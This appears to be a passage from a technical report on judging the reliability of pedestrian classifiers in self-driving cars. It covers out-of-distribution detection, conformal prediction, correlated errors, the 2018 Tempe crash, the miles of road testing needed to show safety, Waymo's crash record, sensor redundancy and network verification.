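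Another approach is to add a detector that warns the planner when an image is unlike the training data. The simplest detector treats images with low confidence scores as unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues tested this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images passed as familiar. At that setting, 78% of photographs of house numbers passed too.

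They then trained the network to give low scores to random noise, including noise altered to raise the score. The share of house numbers that passed dropped to 12%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But the share for CIFAR-100, which contains everyday photographs of other kinds of objects, stayed at 71%. An unusual pedestrian is more like this harder case, since a person in a carnival costume still stands on an ordinary street.

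False alarms limit how sensitive such a detector can be. If it passes 95% of familiar images, the other 5% trigger false alarms. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. To reduce this to about one every 17 minutes, the detector would have to pass 99.99% of familiar images, and it would then miss many more unfamiliar ones.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that in several settings, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data, however large its training set. One difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. A mannequin behind a shop window can look exactly like a person, and the best decision depends on how common mannequins are, which an algorithm cannot learn from a training set without mannequins. Fang and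 colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when there are only finitely many possible inputs, and argued that some practical problems avoid the impossible cases. Developers who use such a detector therefore have to say which kinds of unfamiliar input they expect it to catch, and test it on those.

Even a perfect detector would not catch every error. In the night example, the test images come from the same source as the training images, so pedestrians at night are not a new kind of input, and the detector would not flag them even when the classifier mislabels them. But the detector may flag a new model of scooter that the classifier labels correctly.

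### Conformal prediction

Unlike the methods described so far, conformal prediction provides a guarantee about a new image, and it works with any network. It gives the planner a set of labels instead of a single one. The pedestrian classifier would return "pedestrian", "not pedestrian", both or, in some versions, neither. The guarantee, known as coverage, is that the set contains the right label with at least a chosen probability $1-\alpha$.

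Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version. Developers set aside $n$ labelled images that played no part in training or tuning. For each one they calculate a number $S$ that measures how badly the right label fits, for example 1 minus the score the network gave to that label. They sort these numbers and take as the limit $q$ the one in position

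$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the set includes every label whose $S$ is at most $q$.

The proof takes only a few lines. Assume that the $n$ images and the new one are i.i.d., and that no two values of $S$ are equal (ties can only increase the coverage). If we sort all $n+1$ values, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions. The set contains the right label exactly when the new value is among the $k$ smallest. Therefore

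$$P(\text{the set contains the right label}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof makes no assumption about the network. If the network is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the sets will often contain both labels and be of little use.

For the pedestrian classifier, 99% coverage would be pointless because the plain label is already right 99.5% of the time. Suppose the developers want 99.9% and set aside 9,999 images, so $k$ is 9,990. If the value in that position is 0.97, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.03. An image with scores of 0.98 and 0.02 gets one label, while an image with scores of 0.90 and 0.10 gets both, so the planner can treat it as a possible pedestrian.

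The 99.9% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. With 9,999 images, about one calibration set in 20 would give a failure rate above 0.16% instead of 0.1%. A more serious problem is that images from the same drive are not i.i.d. If the developers use only one image from each of their 100 drives to avoid this, $n$ is 100, and they cannot guarantee more than about 99% without always returning both labels. The guarantee also stops holding if the car moves to a new city. Weighted versions of the method can correct for a known change, such as a doubling of the share of night drives, but not for an unknown one.

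### Why coverage cannot hold for every image

A guarantee of 99.9% allows ten failures in 10,000 images. If 100 of these images show pedestrians at night, all ten failures could be among them, and coverage for this group would be 90%.

Guaranteeing coverage for each image separately would be better, but a method that did so without further assumptions would be useless. Suppose a method guaranteed 95% coverage for every image, whatever the source of the data. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a new image will almost certainly be missing from the calibration set. The calibration data would then look the same whether its correct label was "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian". To guarantee coverage in both cases, the method would have to include each label at least 95% of the time, so it would nearly always return both.

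Foygel Barber and colleagues (2021), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, studied a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the data. They showed that this is about as demanding as requiring overall coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. For 99.9% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of the images, overall coverage would have to be about 99.999%. With fewer than 99,999 independent calibration images, the method would always return both labels.

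These results do not rule out guarantees that rest on assumptions. If similar images usually have the same label, the labels of a new image's neighbours are evidence about its own. But the guarantee then depends on what counts as similar, and an image of a street with a half-hidden pedestrian may be very similar to one of the same street with nobody in it.

Developers can get guarantees for a few groups by naming them in advance. They can calibrate separately for day and night, or use only images of pedestrians to set the limit for the label "pedestrian". The second option guarantees that, say, 99% of all pedestrians have that label in their prediction set. If a tenth of the pedestrians appear at night, coverage at night could still be as low as 90%, so the developers would need a separate calibration for pedestrians at night.

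### Tests before a planner relies on the score

The developers should first write down how the planner will use the score. Suppose the car slows down whenever the score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, it would slow down on 1% of the images in the calibration table, or about once every ten seconds, and this would catch 25 of the 50 errors. A threshold of 0.99 would catch 41 errors but slow the car about every two seconds. The other nine errors have scores above 0.99, so the assessor should look at each of them. The developers could not work out any of these figures from the ECE of 0.1 points alone.

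The assessor also needs these counts for each important condition and separately for real pedestrians. The most dangerous result is a confident miss, a pedestrian whom the network labels "not pedestrian" with a score above the threshold. To show that this happens to fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians at night, the developers need about 3,000 independent examples with no confident misses. They should separately report the number of pedestrians who received no score, based on video labelled by hand without looking at the detector's output.

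After fixing the temperature and every threshold, the developers should repeat the tests on degraded images and on data from cities, dates and cameras that they held out from training. The average score should fall by about as much as the accuracy. If accuracy in a new city drops from 99.5% to 97% and the average score stays at 99.5%, the planner can't tell from the score that accuracy has dropped. For a detector of unfamiliar input, they should report the share of unfamiliar objects it catches and the number of false alarms per hour.

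All these tests must use the exact network and software in the car, and the developers must repeat them after retraining, since a different random seed alone can change the calibration on a new camera. If the score fails a test, the planner should ignore it and assume the error rate the developers measured for the current condition.

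## Turning errors per image into failures per hour and per mile

An assessor who knows a classifier's error rate per image and when to trust its scores may still not know how often the car will hurt someone. A single wrong label rarely matters, because the hypothetical pedestrian classifier labels ten images each second, and danger usually arises only if most of those ten labels are wrong.

### Ten misses in a row

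Suppose the classifier misses a pedestrian in 0.5% of the images that show one, and the car hits someone in its path only after ten misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of this would be

$$0.005^{10} \approx 10^{-23}$$

If a classifier misses a pedestrian in 0.5% of images, and a car hits the pedestrian only when the classifier misses them in ten images in a row, the probability of a collision depends on whether the misses are independent. If they are, it is about 10⁻²³ per encounter. At that rate, a million cars that each met a pedestrian every second since the Big Bang would have hit about four people. But if one cause, such as a dark coat, produces all ten misses, the probability is 0.5%, or one encounter in 200.

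Real errors lie somewhere in between. In a simple model, the classifier misses the first image with a probability of 0.005, and after each miss it misses the next image with probability $r$. The probability of ten misses is then $0.005 \times r^9$:

| Probability of another miss after a miss | Encounters with ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 1 in 10²³ |
| 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
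| 90% | 1 in 520 |
| 99% | 1 in 220 |
| 100% | 1 in 200 |

The miss rate per image is 0.5% in every row, so developers can't distinguish these cases by testing on separate images. They need labelled video with the frames in their original order. Even then, the model may underestimate the failure rate, because someone the classifier has already missed nine times is probably hard to see, so a tenth miss is more likely than a second was after the first.

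It is safer to count whole encounters. By the 3/p rule, the developers need 300,000 independent encounters without ten misses in a row to show that this happens in fewer than one in 100,000. They can then estimate the number of collisions per hour as

$$\lambda = e \, q \, s$$

where $e$ is the number of encounters per hour in which the car has to brake for a pedestrian, $q$ is the probability of ten misses in a row, and $s$ is the probability that nothing else prevents the collision. With two such encounters an hour and $s = 0.1$, the car hits someone about once in 500,000 hours if $q$ is 1 in 100,000, but once in 2,600 hours if $q$ is 1 in 520. Dividing by the average speed gives the rate per mile. The developers have to measure $s$ in situations where the classifier has failed, because whatever hid the person from the classifier may hide them from the backup too.

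### The Tempe crash

In a real car, wrong labels can also do harm by disrupting the stages that follow the classifier. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the car's software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Software's prediction or response |
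|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
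| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, but software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; car sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was walking across the road. A steady wrong label might not have saved her. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up a track, the software predicted that she would follow her lane. It could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk only if it continually classified them as a pedestrian.

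The timeline suggests that the wrong predictions only had to last a short time to keep the car from stopping before the point of impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures puts the car about 48 metres from that point 2.5 seconds before the crash. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and needed 1.4 seconds to build up to that, so it could have stopped the car in about 42 metres. When it recognized the emergency, it had only about 22 metres left, too few to stop. The invented classifier would label 13 images in the 1.3 seconds between those two moments.

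An ordinary error count would record "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" as equally wrong and omit the changes between them. To predict failures caused by these changes, developers also have to count how often a tracked object's label changes and test the tracker on real sequences of labels.

The NTSB named the human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road, as the probable cause of the crash, rather than the car's perception system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently and needlessly. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. No test on labelled images would have revealed either decision. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of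 20 variations. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes.

Uber's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Even if no one had died in those miles, the 3/p rule would have supported only the claim that the cars kill fewer than one person per 190,000 miles. In the United States, about one person dies in traffic per 92 million miles driven.

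### A billionth per flight

Aviation engineers had faced the problem of proving very low failure rates long before. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that receives $K$ inputs per hour and fails on each with the same small probability $p$. It gets through $t$ hours without failing with probability $(1-p)^{Kt}$, so the probability $P$ of at least one failure is

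$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Ktp}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the error rate per input that a target for the whole flight allows:

$$p = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{Kt}$$

With a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights and ten inputs a second, $Kt$ is 360,000 and $p$ is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The pedestrian classifier's test error of 0.5% is almost two trillion times higher.

This comparison overstates how often the system fails, because the formula counts every wrong output as a failure of the whole system, while a car can safely ignore many single wrong labels. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. A classifier with a 0.5% error rate produces 180 wrong labels an hour. If these come in runs of ten on average, they form 18 separate episodes, and the assessor has to find out how many are dangerous.

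A system that just meets the aviation target fails about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, for a single failure:

| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

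Developers normally fix faults as they find them, so they might hope to predict later failure rates by extrapolating from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which testers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program's probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

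### Targets for road vehicles

The aviation target does not apply to cars, and proposals for road vehicles vary widely. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, cite proposals to make automated vehicles a hundred or a thousand times safer than human drivers. To compare these with the aviation figure, the table assumes an average speed of 25 miles per hour:

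| Rate | Per mile | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with human drivers, US, 2013 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A hundred times safer | 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A thousand times safer | 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Aviation target for system failure | – | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The aviation target is about 2,700 times stricter than the human death rate, but less than three times stricter than the most ambitious target for cars. These comparisons are rough, because the aviation target counts failures of a system and the other two rates count deaths from any cause. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The death rate for human drivers is just above that, so a company that wants its cars to be clearly safer has to show a rate in the range that Butler and Finelli considered impossible to test.

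### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock worked out what this means for road tests in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Their simplest test is to drive a set distance without a death. The 3/p rule gives that distance, with miles in place of images. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

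Even a safe fleet can easily fail such a test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. One that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

More precise claims take many more miles to prove. Estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so tests of those rates need fewer miles. A fleet could show that its injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers with 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, and do the same for its crash rate with 1.6 million miles without a reported crash. But a fleet with few minor crashes could still have rare, deadly ones.

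Companies have also published data on disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Disengagements happen often enough to show a trend within months. Zhao and colleagues found such trends useful for planning tests but warned against using them to measure safety. A driver who has learned to trust the car may take over less often, even when it is necessary, and a company that wants a better figure can tell its drivers to intervene less.

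### Adding what the assessor already believes

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. A company usually has other evidence before its cars go onto public roads, such as simulations or emergency braking tests, and Bayesian statistics can include that evidence. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible death rate before the road test, and updates it with the results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution, and when a test produces no deaths, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

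Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior distribution. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states the probability $\theta$ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the rate for any car, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre can burst however good the software is. The method then searches all prior distributions that fit these statements for the one that gives the least confidence that the rate is below $p$.

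If nobody has died, the worst case puts probability $\theta$ exactly on $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

$$\frac{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta\, e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pn}}$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for the miles gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\left(19\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

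Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the human death rate and the goal a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident in advance that the cars meet the goal then needs 69 million miles instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who is 50% confident needs 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure, and one who is 95% confident needs none, because that is already the confidence required.

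The saving of about 206 million miles therefore depends entirely on the stated 90%. If that confidence comes from simulations with no people in wheelchairs, a shorter road test also gives the company less chance to discover the gap. For the assessor with 90% prior confidence, one death would raise the requirement in the worst-case calculation from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the assessor has allowed for the possibility that good cars kill almost nobody, in which case even one death is strong evidence that these cars are not good.

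The method cannot support any claim stricter than the goal, however far the cars drive, because the assessor has said only how likely the cars are to meet the goal, not how likely they are to do better.

Littlewood and Strigini had described a more general limit in the 1990s. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, summarize it, some systems have to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can give enough confidence by itself. Suppose an assessor with no other evidence considers every failure rate equally likely. After $n$ miles without a death, the probability that the next $m$ miles will also pass without one is

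$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

After 10 million miles without a death, there is an even chance of another 10 million without one, but only a 10% chance of another 90 million. Other evidence can improve these odds if the assessor can justify it. Littlewood wrote that even if a system met an ultra-high reliability requirement, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time".

### Logs that do not separate misses from false alarms

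After a failure, the calculation also depends on what the log records about it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that checks the car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail through a false alarm (intervening when there is no danger) or a miss (allowing a dangerous plan). Some logs record only that the monitor failed, not which kind of failure occurred.

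In their example, the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails in at most about one in ten billion decisions, and assumes that neither kind of failure can be rarer than one in 10¹⁵. Until the monitor fails, the assessor reaches the same confidence whether or not the log records the type of failure. If the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor's confidence returns to 95% after roughly ten billion further decisions without a failure if the log omits the type, but only after about ten trillion if the log records it.

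Recording the type of each failure leads to less confidence because a good monitor's failures might be almost all false alarms, with a missed danger only once in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the log shows a miss, a sceptic can argue that the monitor is probably not a good one. The sceptic can't argue this if the log records only that a failure occurred. If the assessor has set a lower limit only for the total failure rate, one failure of a known type permanently removes all confidence, because a good monitor might never fail in that way.

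An assessor who applies a worst-case method to a log that doesn't record failure types may therefore expect a cautious result and get a dangerously optimistic one. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence. Two failures, for example, could be two misses, one miss and one false alarm, or two false alarms.

The enormous numbers come from assumptions such as the limit of one in 10¹⁵. Salako and Muhammad call their targets illustrative and do not convert them into crashes per mile. Recording the type of failure would matter even if these numbers were different, because a miss is usually more dangerous than a false alarm.

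It can be hard to tell which type of failure occurred. If the monitor intervenes and the car brakes safely, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Developers have to reconstruct that from the recorded data, and the answer depends partly on how they model other road users.

Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens if an assessor doubts that successive decisions are independent. Confidence at first grew with each failure-free decision, but after a long enough run it began to fall and eventually approached zero. A bad monitor can go a long time without failing if conditions stay easy, for instance during a dry summer.

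### What Waymo's crash record shows

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles with safety drivers on board. Google's project later became Waymo, which reports over 270 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Waymo puts about 92 million of these in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

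Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. It publishes the differences, from which the approximate totals follow:

| Crashes, regardless of fault | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |

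Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.8, which is 13% of the 58 expected with human drivers.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human benchmark also counts deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles. Waymo's table also does not separate deaths from serious injuries.

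Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's safety research has passed peer review and includes work with Swiss Re, a reinsurance company. A 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The figures on Waymo's website cover many more miles, but Waymo calculates them itself and updates them too often for peer review. The crash counts come from federally required reports. Waymo (2025) notes that the reporting rules changed in June 2025, so an assessor should check whether the counts include the same kinds of crashes before and after that date.

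Quartz also reports two limitations raised by analysts: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare. The results therefore provide little evidence about rural roads, and an average over five cities can hide a weakness in particular places, such as construction zones.

An assessor also cannot work out a classifier's error rate from these results, because they describe a whole vehicle with cameras, radar, lidar and cautious planning software. A camera classifier that misses 5% of pedestrians might still be part of a safe car if the lidar detects nearly all of the missed pedestrians, but the same classifier could be deadly in a car with only cameras.

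### Which human drivers to compare with

Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as fixed, though they explain why it is not. One year's figures give only an estimate, and many minor crashes never reach the police. The paper gives 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but an estimated 382 when unreported ones are included. If a company has to report every scrape and the benchmark includes only police reports, the company's cars look worse than they are. Human driving has also become safer, with deaths falling from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

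The average human driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If removing these crashes lowered the benchmark death rate by 41%, the test would need about 470 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

The type of road also affects the comparison. According to an older version of Waymo's website, the benchmark is for surface streets. Motorways generally have fewer crashes per mile, so comparing motorway miles with that benchmark would make the cars look safer than they are.

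These choices matter less when the difference is very large. If the correct benchmark were half of Waymo's, human drivers would have had 29 crashes with serious injuries instead of 58, and Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer. For a fleet that appeared only 20% better than the benchmark, halving the benchmark would make its crash rate 60% higher than that of human drivers.

### New software and evidence after deployment

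Waymo drove its 270 million miles with more than one version of its software. In a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but points out that it assumes neither the system nor its use changes. Retraining the classifier every few months breaks this assumption, and so does expanding into a new city. Salako and Muhammad likewise restrict their results to the time between significant software updates.

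Starting again from zero after every update would be too strict if most of the system has stayed the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues therefore extended conservative Bayesian inference to cover changes. The assessor states what is known about how the failure rates before and after an update are related, for example how likely the new version is to be no worse. Miles driven before the update then still count as partial evidence, but the assessor needs evidence for the stated relation. A lower average test error is not enough, given the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between networks with equal test errors.

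A large fleet can also collect new evidence quickly. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 58 serious crashes in about 270 million miles, or one per 4.7 million miles. By the 3/p rule, a new software version must drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's total grew by roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so the whole fleet could drive that far in less than a month. Showing the same for deaths would take well over a year at that pace, and the software will probably have changed again by then.

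This evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says it could be impossible to gauge driverless cars' safety accurately until very many are on the road. Early deployment might save lives in the long run because companies would learn faster, but a bad crash could turn the public against the technology. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, along with regulations that change as results come in.

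A company can limit the exposure by enlarging its fleet in stages, which Salako and Muhammad call "confidence bootstrapping". It first runs a few cars for a limited distance, then uses their record to decide how far the next stage may go. For an assessor without other evidence, the formula gives a fleet that has driven ten million miles without a death a 91% chance of driving one million more without one. After an update, the company could install the new version in a small part of the fleet first and keep the old one in the rest, so that fewer people are exposed to the new version if it turns out to be worse.

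## Using redundancy, proofs and simulation in place of road miles

A company that updates its software every few months cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles to test each version. It can try to drive less by testing separate sensor systems one at a time, proving properties of the network mathematically, or simulating dangerous situations. Each method replaces miles with an assumption, and the assessor has to judge how well the company can support that assumption.

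### Multiplying the failure rates of two channels

Suppose a car has two perception channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. Each channel misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 10,000, and the car brakes if either channel reports the object. If the misses are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is

$$0.0001 \times 0.0001 = 10^{-8}$$

or once in 100 million hours. (The danger would be rarer still, because the two misses do harm only if they overlap.)

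By the 3/p rule, the company needs 300 million hours without a failure to show that the whole car fails less than once in 100 million hours. It needs only 30,000 such hours to show that one channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, relies on this argument. It treats the probability of missing a critical object as the probability that its camera subsystem misses the object multiplied by the probability that its radar and lidar subsystem does. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* claims that testing the subsystems separately can reduce the data needed from millions of hours to tens of thousands.

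Many other companies combine the data from all their sensors into a single picture of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that such sensors may cover the same area without being independent. If the software needs all of them to build an accurate picture, the failure of one can make the picture inaccurate.

Separate channels can still fail for a common reason. Let $p$ be the probability that a channel fails in a given hour, and $\beta$ the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both channels. The probability that both fail is then about

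$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With one failure per channel in 10,000 hours, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If 1% of failures are shared, joint failures are a hundred times more frequent than the product of the channels' failure rates. Making each channel ten times more reliable would then make joint failures only about ten times rarer, instead of the hundred times rarer they would be if failures were independent.

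### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1984 and published a full account, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

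Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet eight programs failed at once on some inputs. If failures were independent, this would happen less than once in $10^{15}$ tests, even if the four weakest programs each failed on 1% of inputs and the others on 0.1%.

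Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, report that the experiment rejected independence at the 99% confidence level and that other researchers confirmed the finding. Some supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' statements were inaccurate. Most of the students in the experiment had only a few months of work experience, so professional teams might share fewer mistakes, but an assessor could not assume that they share none.

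One likely cause is that some inputs are hard for every channel. Suppose 1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians are hard, for example because the person is half hidden in heavy rain. Each channel misses the person in half of these encounters and in none of the others. Each channel then misses 0.5% of people, and multiplying the two rates gives one person in 40,000 missed by both. In fact, both miss a quarter of the people in hard encounters, or one in 400 overall, even if neither channel influences the other.

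Neural networks also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) found that image classifiers with different designs shared far more errors than chance would explain. Classifiers and people shared only slightly more errors than expected by chance, which suggests that an attentive human driver may be a more independent backup than another network. Language models share errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset.

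Two different kinds of sensor should share fewer errors than two networks that receive the same image, but there is less public evidence on how many they share. In the nuScenes results, the lidar-based detector and the two camera-based ones all did worse at night, even though lidar supplies its own light. This may mean that different sensors still share some errors, although problems with the night data may explain part of the drop.

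### Mobileye's answer to the objection

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's researchers calculated that without further assumptions a company would have to test its system for more than a billion hours, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They proposed using three subsystems based on different technologies and a majority vote to determine whether a situation is dangerous. The vote also limits false alarms, which would add up if the car braked whenever any one subsystem reported an obstacle.

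If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$, the probability that the majority misses it is at most

$$3\,c\,p^2$$

The factor $c$ allows for dependence between misses. It is 1 if the misses are independent, and 100 if two subsystems miss the same danger a hundred times more often than they would if their misses were independent. The researchers expect $c$ to be small for physical reasons. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss a real object while the lidar reports one that does not exist.

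This is a good reason to prefer different sensors to copies of one sensor, but it does not give a value for $c$. If 1% of failures are shared and each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, $c$ is about 100. If the channels improve to one failure in 100,000 hours and still share 1% of their failures, $c$ rises to about 1,000. An assessor therefore can't measure $c$ on early, unreliable versions of the channels and use the same value for more reliable ones.

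For a target of one missed danger in a billion hours, each subsystem needs about 160,000 hours of testing without a failure if $c$ is 1, and about 1.6 million if $c$ is 100.

Developers can estimate how often channels fail together by recording all channels at once and checking the lidar's output each time the cameras failed. To show that the lidar fails in fewer than 1% of these cases, they need about 300 independent camera failures, all of which the lidar caught. At one camera failure in 10,000 hours, collecting them would take three million hours. Misses lasting only one or two images are much more common and would give an earlier estimate, but the cameras and lidar may fail together more often in serious misses, because these have more severe causes.

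A short test that finds no joint failures is weak evidence that programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. If the testers then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Mobileye also uses different algorithms within each subsystem. For example, it detects vehicles both by recognizing patterns in one camera's image and by triangulating between several cameras. This can catch faults in either algorithm, but if glare hides a person from all the cameras, neither algorithm can find them.

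### What a network verifier checks

A network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a given set. For a pedestrian classifier, the set is usually one test image and every version of it in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. The verifier tries to prove that "pedestrian" keeps the higher score in all of them, or to find one in which it does not.

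Suppose only one pixel can change, by an amount $x$ between −1 and 1, and the network has two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x)$$

The lead of "pedestrian" over "not pedestrian" is

$$m = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2$$

The label stays the same as long as $m$ is positive. A quick way to check this is to bound each neuron separately. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so $m$ is at least $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. This bound is too loose to prove that the label stays the same, because it allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1.

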